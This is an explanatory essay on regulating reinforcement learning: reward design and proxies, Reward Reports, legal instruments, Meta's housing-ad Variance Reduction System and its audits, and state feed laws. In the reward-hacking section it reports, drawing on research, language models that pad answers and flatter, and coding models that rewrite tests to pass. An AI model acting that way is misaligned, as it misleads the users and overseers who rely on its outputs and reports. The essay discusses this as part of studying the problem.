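# Audits, certification, liability and other ways to regulate reinforcement learning systems

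## How reward design works, and where the law can touch it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximise the total. People choose the rule that produces the reward. Engineers have used RL to play board games, cool data centres, recommend videos and train chatbots. In each case, developers specify what counts as doing well rather than what the system will do, and the resulting behaviour is sometimes not what they foresaw.

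In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that the main risk of ordinary machine learning lies in its outputs, such as an unfair decision, while the main risk of RL lies in how designers specify the task. Regulators of RL therefore need to examine the task specification, because an inspector who examines only outputs sees problems after designers have already built them in.

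### The objective

An RL system works in steps. At step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, meaning whatever it can detect about its surroundings, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$, which the reward function computes from the state and the action. Technical papers call the rule for choosing actions a "policy"; Gilbert and colleagues say "behavioural policy", so that nobody confuses it with public policy. Training looks for the behavioural policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

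$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The sum adds up rewards from the start, $t=0$, to the last step, $H$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value, an average over everything that might happen while the system follows $\pi$, since nobody can predict exactly what users or traffic will do. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, shows that when $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts, and engineers call the system myopic. As a rough guide, a system with $\gamma=1-1/T$ takes into account rewards up to about $T$ steps ahead.

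Supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, has the simpler aim of predicting a label, such as how long a person will watch a video. Developers judge it by its accuracy. An RL system chooses which video to show, and that choice changes what it observes next.

*Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a white paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses a thermostat to illustrate three kinds of feedback. Switching on the furnace when the room is cold is control feedback, because the action depends on the current state. A smart thermostat that analyses past readings and revises its own settings adds behavioural feedback, the trial and error that defines RL. The household may then start to dress differently, or other appliances may draw more power in the warmer rooms. These changes are exogenous feedback, which occurs outside the designers'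 specification and has no term in the reward.

### One app, two rewards

Suppose an app plays one video after another. The state is the user's viewing history, and the action is the choice of the next video. The developers have to choose a reward. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Video A | Video B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average minutes watched | 12 | 8 |
| Share of viewers who regret it the next day | 0.6 | 0.1 |
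| Reward 1: minutes | 12 | 8 |
| Reward 2: minutes − 10 × share who regret | 6 | 7 |

The system learns to show A under the first reward and B under the second, even though the videos, users and learning algorithm are the same. The only difference is one added penalty term, multiplied by 10. The system would still learn to show B with any multiplier above 8, but below 8 it would show A. An engineer who chooses 7 because it tests well has therefore made a decision that affects how other people spend their evenings, probably without thinking of it that way.

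The horizon matters as much. Suppose the reward is plain minutes again, and the app shows each person one video a day, always of the same kind. Half of A's viewers come back the next day and 80% of B's do, and anyone who skips a day never returns. A myopic system still picks A, 12 minutes to 8. With $\gamma=0.9$ per day, which means looking roughly ten days ahead, the expected discounted total is $12/(1-0.9\times0.5)$, about 21.8, for A and $8/(1-0.9\times0.8)$, about 28.6, for B. So a longer horizon can have the same effect as the regret penalty. But it can also widen A's lead if A is compulsive. If 90% of A's viewers return, its total rises to about 63. Gilbert and colleagues worry about this case, and describe a recommender that learns to detect when someone is about to leave and intervenes to keep them there.

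Google has tested this choice on a live service. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an experiment on YouTube, where the existing system scored videos by immediate expected engagement and the RL version maximised cumulative engagement over a capped number of days. The researchers kept the network structure and all the input features identical, so an auditor who compared only the two systems' data and architecture would have found no notable difference.

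A penalty is also weaker than a ban. Under the second reward, a 20-minute video that every viewer regrets scores $20-10=10$ and beats both A and B. To rule out such a video, developers need a constraint, a limit that applies no matter how many minutes people watch. Penalties have another weakness, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI post, because the system has to estimate which actions might be harmful before the penalty can steer it away from them.

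There is evidence that maximising the time people spend on a feed can conflict with what they want from it. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users steer themselves, notes that most social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, and cites experimental and observational work that links such ranking to addictive and regrettable use. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds and compared the results with a feed that maximised engagement from the same pool of items. The feeds differed sharply at the top, the part people see, where the engagement ranking put engagement ahead of trustworthiness. They converged further down because the pool was limited. The study covered only one age group and one kind of content, and people may assemble a more high-minded feed for a study than the one they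 would really read.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Minutes watched is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and call the reward misspecified when $\tilde r$ ranks outcomes differently from $r^*$. If regret indicates what viewers get out of a video, minutes watched is a misspecified reward in the app above.

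For many proxies, a higher score usually goes with better quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual behaviour, where that correlation no longer holds. This is Goodhart's law: once people aim at a measure, it stops measuring well. The result is reward hacking, where the system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In the white paper's example, designers reward an agent for getting close to the far side of a maze, and it learns to walk around the maze.

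Wang and colleagues explain the pattern as compression. A reward reduces many things people care about to one number, so different behaviours can end up with the same score. The first reward scores twelve minutes of delighted viewing the same as twelve minutes of autoplay to a sleeping user, and if sleeping users are easier to produce, training will tend to produce them. Wang and colleagues also find padding and flattery in language models, and rewritten tests in models that write and run code. They offer this account as a hypothesis, but it fits a wide range of cases.

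*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a 2026 paper, repeats an earlier division of designers' mistakes into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. In the app, setting the regret penalty at 2 when it should be 10 would be misweighting. Treating minutes as if they were enjoyment would be an ontological error, and counting regret only among adults who answer surveys would be a scope error. A law that fixes the size of the penalty corrects only the misweighting.

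The other division concerns how the gap opens up. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the app, the regressional variant would roughly mean that the top-scoring videos are partly just lucky, and the extremal that a link between minutes and enjoyment holds for a quarter of an hour but breaks at five hours. In the causal variant, autoplay would raise minutes without raising the enjoyment that used to cause them. In the adversarial variant, video makers would pad their videos once they knew that minutes are rewarded. The paper also reports a general finding from the literature, that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Rules that depend on intent will therefore miss much of the problem, since the app can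 leave users regretful without anyone at the firm wanting that.

### Four design choices and three branches of law

Gilbert and colleagues divide designers' decisions into four types and identify a characteristic risk for each. Most of their examples come from driving.

| Design choice | What designers decide | Example | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the system plans | Too short, and a car slams on the brakes at each stop sign; too long, and it crawls along to prepare for congestion miles away | Inappropriate flow |
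| Defining rewards | Which measurements count, and how much | Nobody can define good driving perfectly, so designers reward the absence of collisions | Reward hacking |
| Pruning information | Which states and actions the system can use | At a four-way stop a car registers distances but not a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave | Regulatory capture |
| Training multiple agents | How many learning systems share an environment | A fleet redefines the flow of traffic to suit its own cars | Goodhart's law |

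The white paper uses some of these labels in unusual ways. "Inappropriate flow" means that information passes between people or institutions in ways existing norms would not allow, because a longer horizon brings more of life within the system's reach. "Regulatory capture" normally means that an industry has bent its regulator to its own interests, but here it happens through technology, when a firm's sensors become the main interface to the road and public agencies start to redesign streets around what the sensors can detect. The white paper uses "Goodhart's law" only when other agents respond strategically to a metric.

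The white paper then matches each type of feedback to a branch of law. It pairs control feedback with antitrust because a system that steers a whole domain, such as a city's traffic, gives its owner something like market power. Courts could apply the rule of reason (a weighing of a practice's effects on competition) or treat a large fleet as a common carrier that owes everyone fair access. Behavioural feedback is paired with liability, where the question is whether designers could have foreseen what the system would learn. Exogenous feedback is paired with administrative law, which governs how public agencies act and give reasons, because agencies already oversee domains as they change in ways legislators did not foresee. If a private system performs a public function, courts might even hold it to the constitutional limits that bind the state.

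The antitrust pairing looks the weakest. It rests on an analogy between an agent's control of its environment and a firm's control of a market, but a feed can do a lot of harm even in a competitive market, and competition for attention may well make it worse. Liability is a better fit, though the white paper describes how hard it can be to assign fault. In its example, a fleet has learned to game the traffic signals of a residential neighbourhood. The fault might lie with designers who failed to document the behaviour, city planners who let the fleet in despite a warning, or managers who hid the documents. Who was at fault can decide a negligence case, but it matters less under strict liability, where the producer pays for the harm regardless of how much care it took.

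### What a Reward Report records

The white paper proposes the Reward Report, a document that describes what a system optimises and why, so that such questions can be answered. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template with six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Designers list the metrics inside the reward and explain where they came from. They also list oversight metrics, which they monitor, and explain why they kept these out of the reward. They record known cases of reward hacking in the field, how they scaled the terms of the reward against one another, and which dynamics they left outside the system's scope. The white paper also proposes that they record the specifications they considered and rejected.

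For the video app, the report would show that someone tried a regret penalty of 10 and then dropped it, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use that as evidence.

The template also has designers set a schedule for revising the report and name events that trigger an early revision, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. The worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. The report on it raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take it offline, and who can veto its public operation.

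Meta's team helped with that report voluntarily. Nothing in the scheme obliges a firm to write a report, to write it truthfully, to show it to anyone, or to change a reward that looks bad in it, so the reports can bind firms only if some other instrument backs them. The template makes designers responsible for keeping the report up to date, but they have the least reason to record their own doubts because, as the white paper argues, documentation makes harms more foreseeable and so makes negligence easier to prove. The project's team says on its website, Reward Reports, that many questions remain about how the framework applies to different uses of RL. The white paper presents the reports as a step toward the long-term goal of certifying RL systems domain by domain.

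### The instruments, and five places to apply them

| Instrument | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Audit | An examination of a system or firm against stated criteria by someone other than its developers |
| Certification | A formal finding, usually before sale or use, that a product meets a standard |
| Licence | Official permission to operate, which an authority can make conditional, suspend or withdraw |
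| Incident reporting | A duty to tell an authority about specified failures or harms |
| Recall | A duty to repair or withdraw a product already in use; for software, usually an update |
| Prohibition | A rule that forbids a practice, a design or a use outright |
| Consent decree | A settlement between a government and a firm that a court approves and can enforce |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm, either only when care was lacking (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability) |

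Audits, certification, liability and other forms of regulation all act on a reinforcement learning system at one or more of five points: its objective, constraints on that objective, the data and signals the system uses, permission to deploy or update it, and the cost of harm after it occurs.

The most direct approach is to change $r_t$. A law could forbid rewards based on minutes watched for users under 16, or a consent decree could require the app's owner to add the regret penalty. Somebody then has to choose the penalty's weight, and any measure the regulator specifies is also a proxy. If regret is measured by a survey, the system may learn to recommend videos that people regret watching but don't report regretting.

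Constraints limit what the system may do to earn its reward, without changing the reward itself. When Google used RL to control the cooling of its data centres, human operators set safety limits and the system checked its actions against them in two layers. For the app, a constraint might be no autoplay after midnight. A large practical advantage of such a rule is that outsiders can check it without seeing any code. The drawback is that optimisation continues right up to the limit, so the app will be as hard to put down just before midnight as it was without the rule.

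Rules about data and signals restrict or add to what goes into $s_t$. Without a user's age, the app cannot directly learn that teenagers watch A for longer. It may still learn this indirectly from their viewing history, so removing a field from the data rarely removes the information.

Licensing and certification apply to the finished product, so a licensing authority or certifier need not understand the reward if it can test the trained behavioural policy. This is easiest when the policy doesn't change after approval. According to the white paper, offline RL, where a system learns once from a fixed set of past data, is simpler to document because there is only one policy and one dataset to describe, although both can become outdated as the world changes. A system that keeps learning after approval soon differs from the one the certifier tested, and the authority has to decide which updates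 count as a new product. Incident reports and recalls extend the same control to systems already in use.

The cost of harm afterwards enters the firm's accounts and leaves the formula untouched. Liability reaches the reward only if someone at the firm turns the expected bill into a penalty term, and if the bill is large enough: when a regretted viewing costs the firm the equivalent of ten minutes' revenue but only one injured user in ten ever collects, the expected cost is one minute, and the app goes on showing A. (Whether liability of this kind does better than rules fixed in advance is an old dispute in the economics of law.)

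Audits can apply at more than one point. An auditor with enough access can examine the objective directly through an ablation study, removing one term of the reward at a time, retraining the system, and observing how its behaviour changes. Gilbert and colleagues recommend this to designers as a way to find a metric that plays an outsized role. An auditor without that access can examine only the system's outputs. Oversight metrics help here, because a metric that nobody optimises is more likely to remain reliable. Regulation may weaken that protection, because a firm whose licence depends on its regret score has a reason to optimise the score.

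### Systems that use reinforcement learning only in part

Many deployed systems described as RL use it only partly or not at all. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues found that Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat matched content to users mainly by supervised learning. Typically, a set of models predicts clicks or viewing time, and engineers write the rule that turns the predictions into a ranking. Full RL was impractical because there were millions of possible videos to choose from, no one can model human behaviour well, and the models were so large that engineers could retrain them once a day at most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds that RL methods are brittle, need a lot of data, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

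Bandit algorithms, which advertisers use widely, fall in between. A bandit tries actions and learns from rewards, but ignores any effect its choice may have on the user's later state. It can still hack its reward, but it cannot plan a sequence of steps that changes the user. Language models are the clearest case of RL in wide use today, though RL is only one of several stages in their training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use RL to raise its score from a reward model that imitates human judgements, or from an automatic check such as a unit test.

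A law that applied only to "reinforcement learning" would thus miss much of what it was meant to regulate. When engineers retrain a click predictor every night on the clicks that its own ranking produced, people rather than code complete the feedback loop (the white paper calls this "human-driven RL"), and the choice of what to predict functions as a reward. This also limits the evidence, because hardly anyone has measured how an audit or a recall affects an RL system in the strict sense, and we have to rely on results from other software. Those results apply best where a firm was optimising a number and a regulator tried to change either that number or the behaviour it produced, and less well where the software stayed the same after inspection, since an RL system may keep changing.

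## A settlement that set the target: Meta's housing advertisements

In one case, a government's compliance target was used almost directly as the reward for an RL system. On 21 June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing advertisements and filed a settlement with the company the same day. A federal judge in New York approved the settlement within a week and kept the power to enforce it, so it works as a consent decree.

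The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three accusations. The first is that Meta let advertisers choose their audience by race, sex and other traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. The second is that it offered a tool that used those traits, among other things, to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The third is that its delivery algorithms relied on such traits when they picked which members of the chosen audience would see an ad. The third accusation is the one that matters here, because even if a landlord chooses a neutral audience, the algorithm can still show the ad mostly to one group.

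Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 (the most the Act allowed), withdrew the lookalike tool for housing ads and promised to build a "Variance Reduction System", or VRS. The agreement did not set numerical targets for the VRS. If the two sides could not agree on them by the end of 2022, the agreement would lapse and the lawsuit could go ahead. The penalty was tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the threat of a trial was probably its main incentive to agree. The parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, a few days late and with the judge's permission.

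### The measure

The settlement compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. The actual audience is the part of it that sees the housing ad. For each demographic group $g$, the delivery ratio $d_g$ is the group's share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one display of the ad to one person. The eligible ratio $e_g$ is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those thirty days. The variance of an ad is then

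$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|e_g-d_g\right|$$

Suppose men received 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women 0.6, while the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each. The variance (not the statistical measure of the same name) is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1+0.1)=0.1$, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the two distributions to match. Meta calculates one variance for sex and another for race, with four racial categories: African American, Hispanic, White and other. It takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not store their race, so it estimates race from surnames, postcodes and census statistics using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

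The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If an eligible audience has 50 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 50 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% men, and an ad shown equally to men and women has a variance of 0.1. The baseline also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. An ad aimed at a mostly White suburb can have a variance of zero with a mostly White audience, because the settlement covers only the skew that Meta's algorithms add.

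The parties agreed on targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance from their baseline stays within 10%, and within 5%. A joint letter to the judge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) set targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the letter describes as the vast majority. It also gives the results that Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, confirmed for early 2023 and the summer of 2024.

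| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets are slightly lower when the count includes smaller ads, down to 300 impressions. For race at the 10% threshold, the target is then 80.1% instead of 81.0%. Under either target, about a fifth of ads may exceed that threshold, and the agreement doesn't limit by how much.

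### The controller

Meta's engineers, not the government, chose to use RL. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Meta measures variance only in batches and adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, so feedback on any decision is delayed, aggregated and noisy. RL is suited to learning from such feedback.

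The system acts on the auction that Meta runs whenever it has a slot to fill. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, who later tested the VRS from outside, give the formula for an ad's total value. With the VRS multiplier $m$ added, the formula in Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, becomes

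$$\text{total value}=m\times\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. This prediction can introduce skew, because a group predicted to click less will be shown fewer ads, whatever the advertiser intended. In an invented example, a bid of $10 times an action rate of 0.02, plus a quality score of 0.05, gives a total of 0.25, and the ad loses to a rival at 0.30. Multiplying the bid by anything above 1.25 would make the ad win.

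At each auction the controller receives an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity. It also receives the sign of the ad's current variance for each group, which shows whether the ad has so far reached too few or too many women, Hispanic users, and so on. The controller then either raises the bid or leaves it unchanged. Meta uses the same multiplier for every raise, large enough to have put a housing ad at the top of the auction about 40% of the time in past data. Another version of the system cuts the bid instead of leaving it unchanged, by enough to send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

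The reward arrives at the end of each batch of impressions:

$$R=-\sum_{g}\operatorname{sign}(v_g)\,\Delta n_g$$

Here $v_g$ is the delivery ratio minus the eligible ratio at the start of the batch, and $\Delta n_g$ is the number of impressions that group $g$ received during it. If women were underserved at the start and a batch of 100 impressions goes to 60 women and 40 men, the reward is $60-40=20$. If women were overserved, $v_g$ has the opposite sign and the same batch earns −20.

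This is a fairly simple form of RL. The controller's choices do not affect which user turns up next, so it does not need to plan ahead, and Timmaraju and colleagues compare its task to a bandit problem. The remaining difficulty is working out which impressions in a batch earned the reward. To do this, they train a neural network to score each impression whose bid was raised, so that the scores in a batch add up to the batch's reward. In use, the controller raises the bid whenever the predicted score is above zero. Training takes place in a simulator that replays logged auctions with random bid changes, and the behavioural policy stays fixed afterwards.

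Meta withholds each user's sex and race from the controller. But when women are underserved, the correct score for an impression is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, so the network can do well only by estimating the viewer's sex from the embedding. Meta relies on the noise in the counts to keep those estimates rough.

Timmaraju and colleagues report a two-week test on live traffic. The share of housing ads with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for gender and 54% for race when the system could both raise and cut bids, and by 54% and 30% when it could only raise them. The simulator had predicted larger reductions, of 92% and 68%, when the system could do both. They give only relative reductions, not the starting levels. In the first months of full operation, 22.8% of the larger ads were still over the limit for race. If the 54% reduction for race also applied then, about half would have been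 over the limit without the VRS, though this is a rough guess because the two populations of ads were different.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays its fees, with the government's consent. This arrangement raises the usual doubts about an auditor's independence. The firm had to verify a compliance report from Meta every four months. It issued five reports covering January 2023 to August 2024 and found in each that Meta had met every target.

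For the fifth of these, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions for each housing ad by sex and by estimated race, for both the eligible and the actual audience. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad and the overall coverage, and its figures matched Meta's in every row. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse had less evidence about whether the counts themselves were right, because it did not have impression data for individual users.

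To make up for this, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and had Meta run parts of its measurement process on them. Meta's sampling of users looked random, and its race estimates were consistent with Guidehouse's own. Guidehouse also found that coverage was sensitive to the cut-off Meta used when assigning people to a race, but accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as standard practice. It then checked impressions missing from the count, for instance because Meta could not determine a user's postcode, and ads for which Meta had sampled too few users. When it treated all the affected ads as failures, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0% among ads with at least 300 impressions, still above the target of 80.1%.

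Guidehouse's work with invented users went beyond recomputing a formula from Meta's data, which is all that Imana and colleagues say the reviewer does. But they are right about the larger limitation. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no data on what advertisers paid. The settlement let it request more information from Meta, and eventually take a refusal to the judge, but only for information it needed to verify the agreed metrics. It was not asked to determine whether more people were seeing housing ads.

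### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Since Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, they used ads for other things: a hair product, which they expected to skew towards Black women; golf, which they expected to skew towards White men; two universities; an insurance product; and a financial product. With six ads, two attributes (race and sex) and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs of labelled and unlabelled ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

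The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, and each contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. So for the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another, and inferred viewers' race from their region.

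The VRS clearly reduced variance by race, which was above 10% without it and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs, and below 5% with it in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was little to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of their own VRS ads as the baseline, which meant those ads were bound to sit close to it. But that baseline, 42% Black and 58% White, is very near the make-up of the audiences after Meta had matched the voter lists to real accounts (43% and 57%), so this circularity does not explain the result.

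Ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per thousand people reached rose by 12.02%. These findings largely overlap, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Some of the difference may come from other advertisers' competition, because the paired ads ran on separate audiences to stop them bidding against each other. The campaigns were also short, and the VRS took a few hours to have any effect. A month-long campaign might produce better or worse results.

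*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced in October 2023 that Meta was also running the VRS on US employment and credit ads, where no settlement requires it. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair-product ad on three audiences. The people who saw the ad were 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as employment or credit, which is close to the 60–65% with no label. Under the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%. One ad is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same system does much less without a binding target. Meta has published no coverage targets for these categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is meeting its own aims.

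### A legal metric as the reward

The VRS counts impressions because the settlement measures fairness by impressions. Timmaraju and colleagues explain that they received the fairness requirements for housing ads as impression outcomes. Anything the lawyers left out of that metric is therefore also missing from the reward, so the controller is not trained to protect it.

Above all, they left out how many different people saw an ad. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has an even split of impressions. Treating impressions as access to housing is a mistake, like treating minutes watched as enjoyment. Nothing in the reward discourages the VRS from balancing its figures by repeating ads to the same few users, though nobody has shown that it does this. The researchers would measure variance by the number of individuals reached.

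Another gap is what Imana and colleagues, following earlier writers, call levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less. An ad seen by 600 women and 400 men can reach an even split by losing 200 women, without any more men seeing it. Something similar happened in their test of the hair-product ad, where the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six pairs. The controller's design may be partly responsible. Its reward favours extra impressions for the underserved group, but Meta's engineers added the option of cutting bids by hand, outside the reward, which reduced variance much further in their tests. Cutting the bid for an overserved group improves the metric even if no additional people see the ad. Imana and colleagues propose requiring that the VRS not lower an ad's total impressions.

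The third problem is that coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues took about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target lets 19% of ads exceed the limit for race. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. The calculation is about political ads, and Imana and colleagues do not accuse Meta of exempting the largest ads. The VRS reward applies to large and small ads alike, so somebody at Meta would have to decide to exempt the large ones. Separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns would prevent this, and Guidehouse could have tested for it with the per-ad impression data it already had.

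Oversight metrics would have helped with all of this. The number of people reached in each group and the cost per person would be obvious choices. But the form Meta used to report to Guidehouse had columns for impressions and variance and not for either of these, so the reviewer was checking the VRS against almost the same quantity it had been trained to improve.

### Splitting the budget, and Meta's reasons

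Imana and colleagues also tested a much cruder method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. This suggests that making delivery fairer does not fully explain the loss of reach under the VRS. The researchers do not present the method as a finished solution, and they warn that spending the same amount on each group may not produce equal numbers of impressions.

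They propose that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the same race estimates it already uses for the VRS. I doubt that Meta could do this as easily as they suggest. The VRS uses those estimates only in aggregate. To run a separate campaign for Black women, Meta would have to label individual users by race and decide what to show them on that basis. The Justice Department's complaint had accused Meta of classifying users by race.

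Privacy is also the trade-off that Meta stresses most. In a post on its AI blog, Meta (2023) says that it kept individual traits away from the VRS and added noise to the measurements. It also lists several difficulties. Measurements reach the controller late, and small ads end before it can make many corrections. Its goals can also conflict. If an ad has reached too few women and too many Black users, raising the bid for a Black woman would help correct the first imbalance but worsen the second. Meta resolves this by a vote between the sex and race controllers, and a tie means no raise. The post also treats the choice of baseline as an open question. It does not discuss the cost to advertisers, where the outside test found the clearest harm.

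The noise has also made outside checking harder, since Meta can attribute a discrepancy to it. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta didn't disclose the strength of the noise to the public or the reviewer. They may be wrong about the reviewer, because Guidehouse says the compliance agreement it worked from defines the noise settings.

### After June 2026

It is not clear what happened when court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, a final report or the end of the VRS. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case dates from January 2025, before Guidehouse's sixth report was due, and lists the first five. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no filing after January 2023, so for almost three years neither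 side had asked the judge to enforce, change or end anything.

The judge can enforce the agreement only during its term. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to run the VRS, hit the coverage targets or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and under the agreement's text the government could sue again over later conduct, since it released only the claims it had when the settlement took effect. Meta may well have kept the system, since it extended it to other ads without being told to. But the weak results for employment and credit ads suggest that a VRS without targets might not do very much. Anyone with an advertising account and a copy of North Carolina's voter file could check by running the 36 pairs again, which took 72 ads at $20 each, or $1,440.

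## Laws against feeds and companions designed to hold attention

The housing settlement set a numerical target for Meta, but lawmakers concerned about compulsive use of social media have seldom set one. New York and California restrict the data a feed may use. China's rules and the European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta address the objective a feed is designed to optimize, but without numerical targets.

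### New York and California

California's SB 976 forbids platforms to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The definition in California's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* covers any feed that picks or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, whether or not the feed is addictive. It exempts most search results, private messages and posts from accounts the viewer has asked to see. It also exempts the next item in a series, as long as video doesn't start automatically.

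The definition applies whatever reward the feed is trained on. A feed trained to keep regret low is still an "addictive feed" if it learns from a teenager's viewing history. The definition does not cover a feed that shows the same hundred gripping videos to every teenager in the state. A teenager's standing request for more science and fewer fights would probably count as information provided by the user, because the exemption for requests covers particular posts and authors and does not mention topics.

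Operators must also let parents cap the time a child spends on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day. From 1 January 2027 they must assess whether a user is a minor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes these duties and gives the fullest account of the litigation over the law. In 2024 the court denied a request to block the feed provisions from NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, largely agreed in 2025 and held that each platform would have to argue from the facts of its own algorithm. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, and the district court denied their motions for a preliminary injunction on 5 August 2026.

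The same judge later refused to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal, because they had not shown that compliance would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies filed their arguments with the appeals court in September, as MediaPost reported in *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026), and California responded on 6 October. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. California went further in September, when its governor signed a law that bars companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, and another that requires AI companies to add guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

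New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, uses much the same definition. Chronological feeds and followed accounts generally fall outside it, according to *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The Act also bars notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission. The state attorney general issued the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Global Dating Insights' *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors* reports that the rules apply to platforms where addictive feeds take up at least 20% of the time that monthly active users spend, so a platform at 21% might avoid them by adding other activities.

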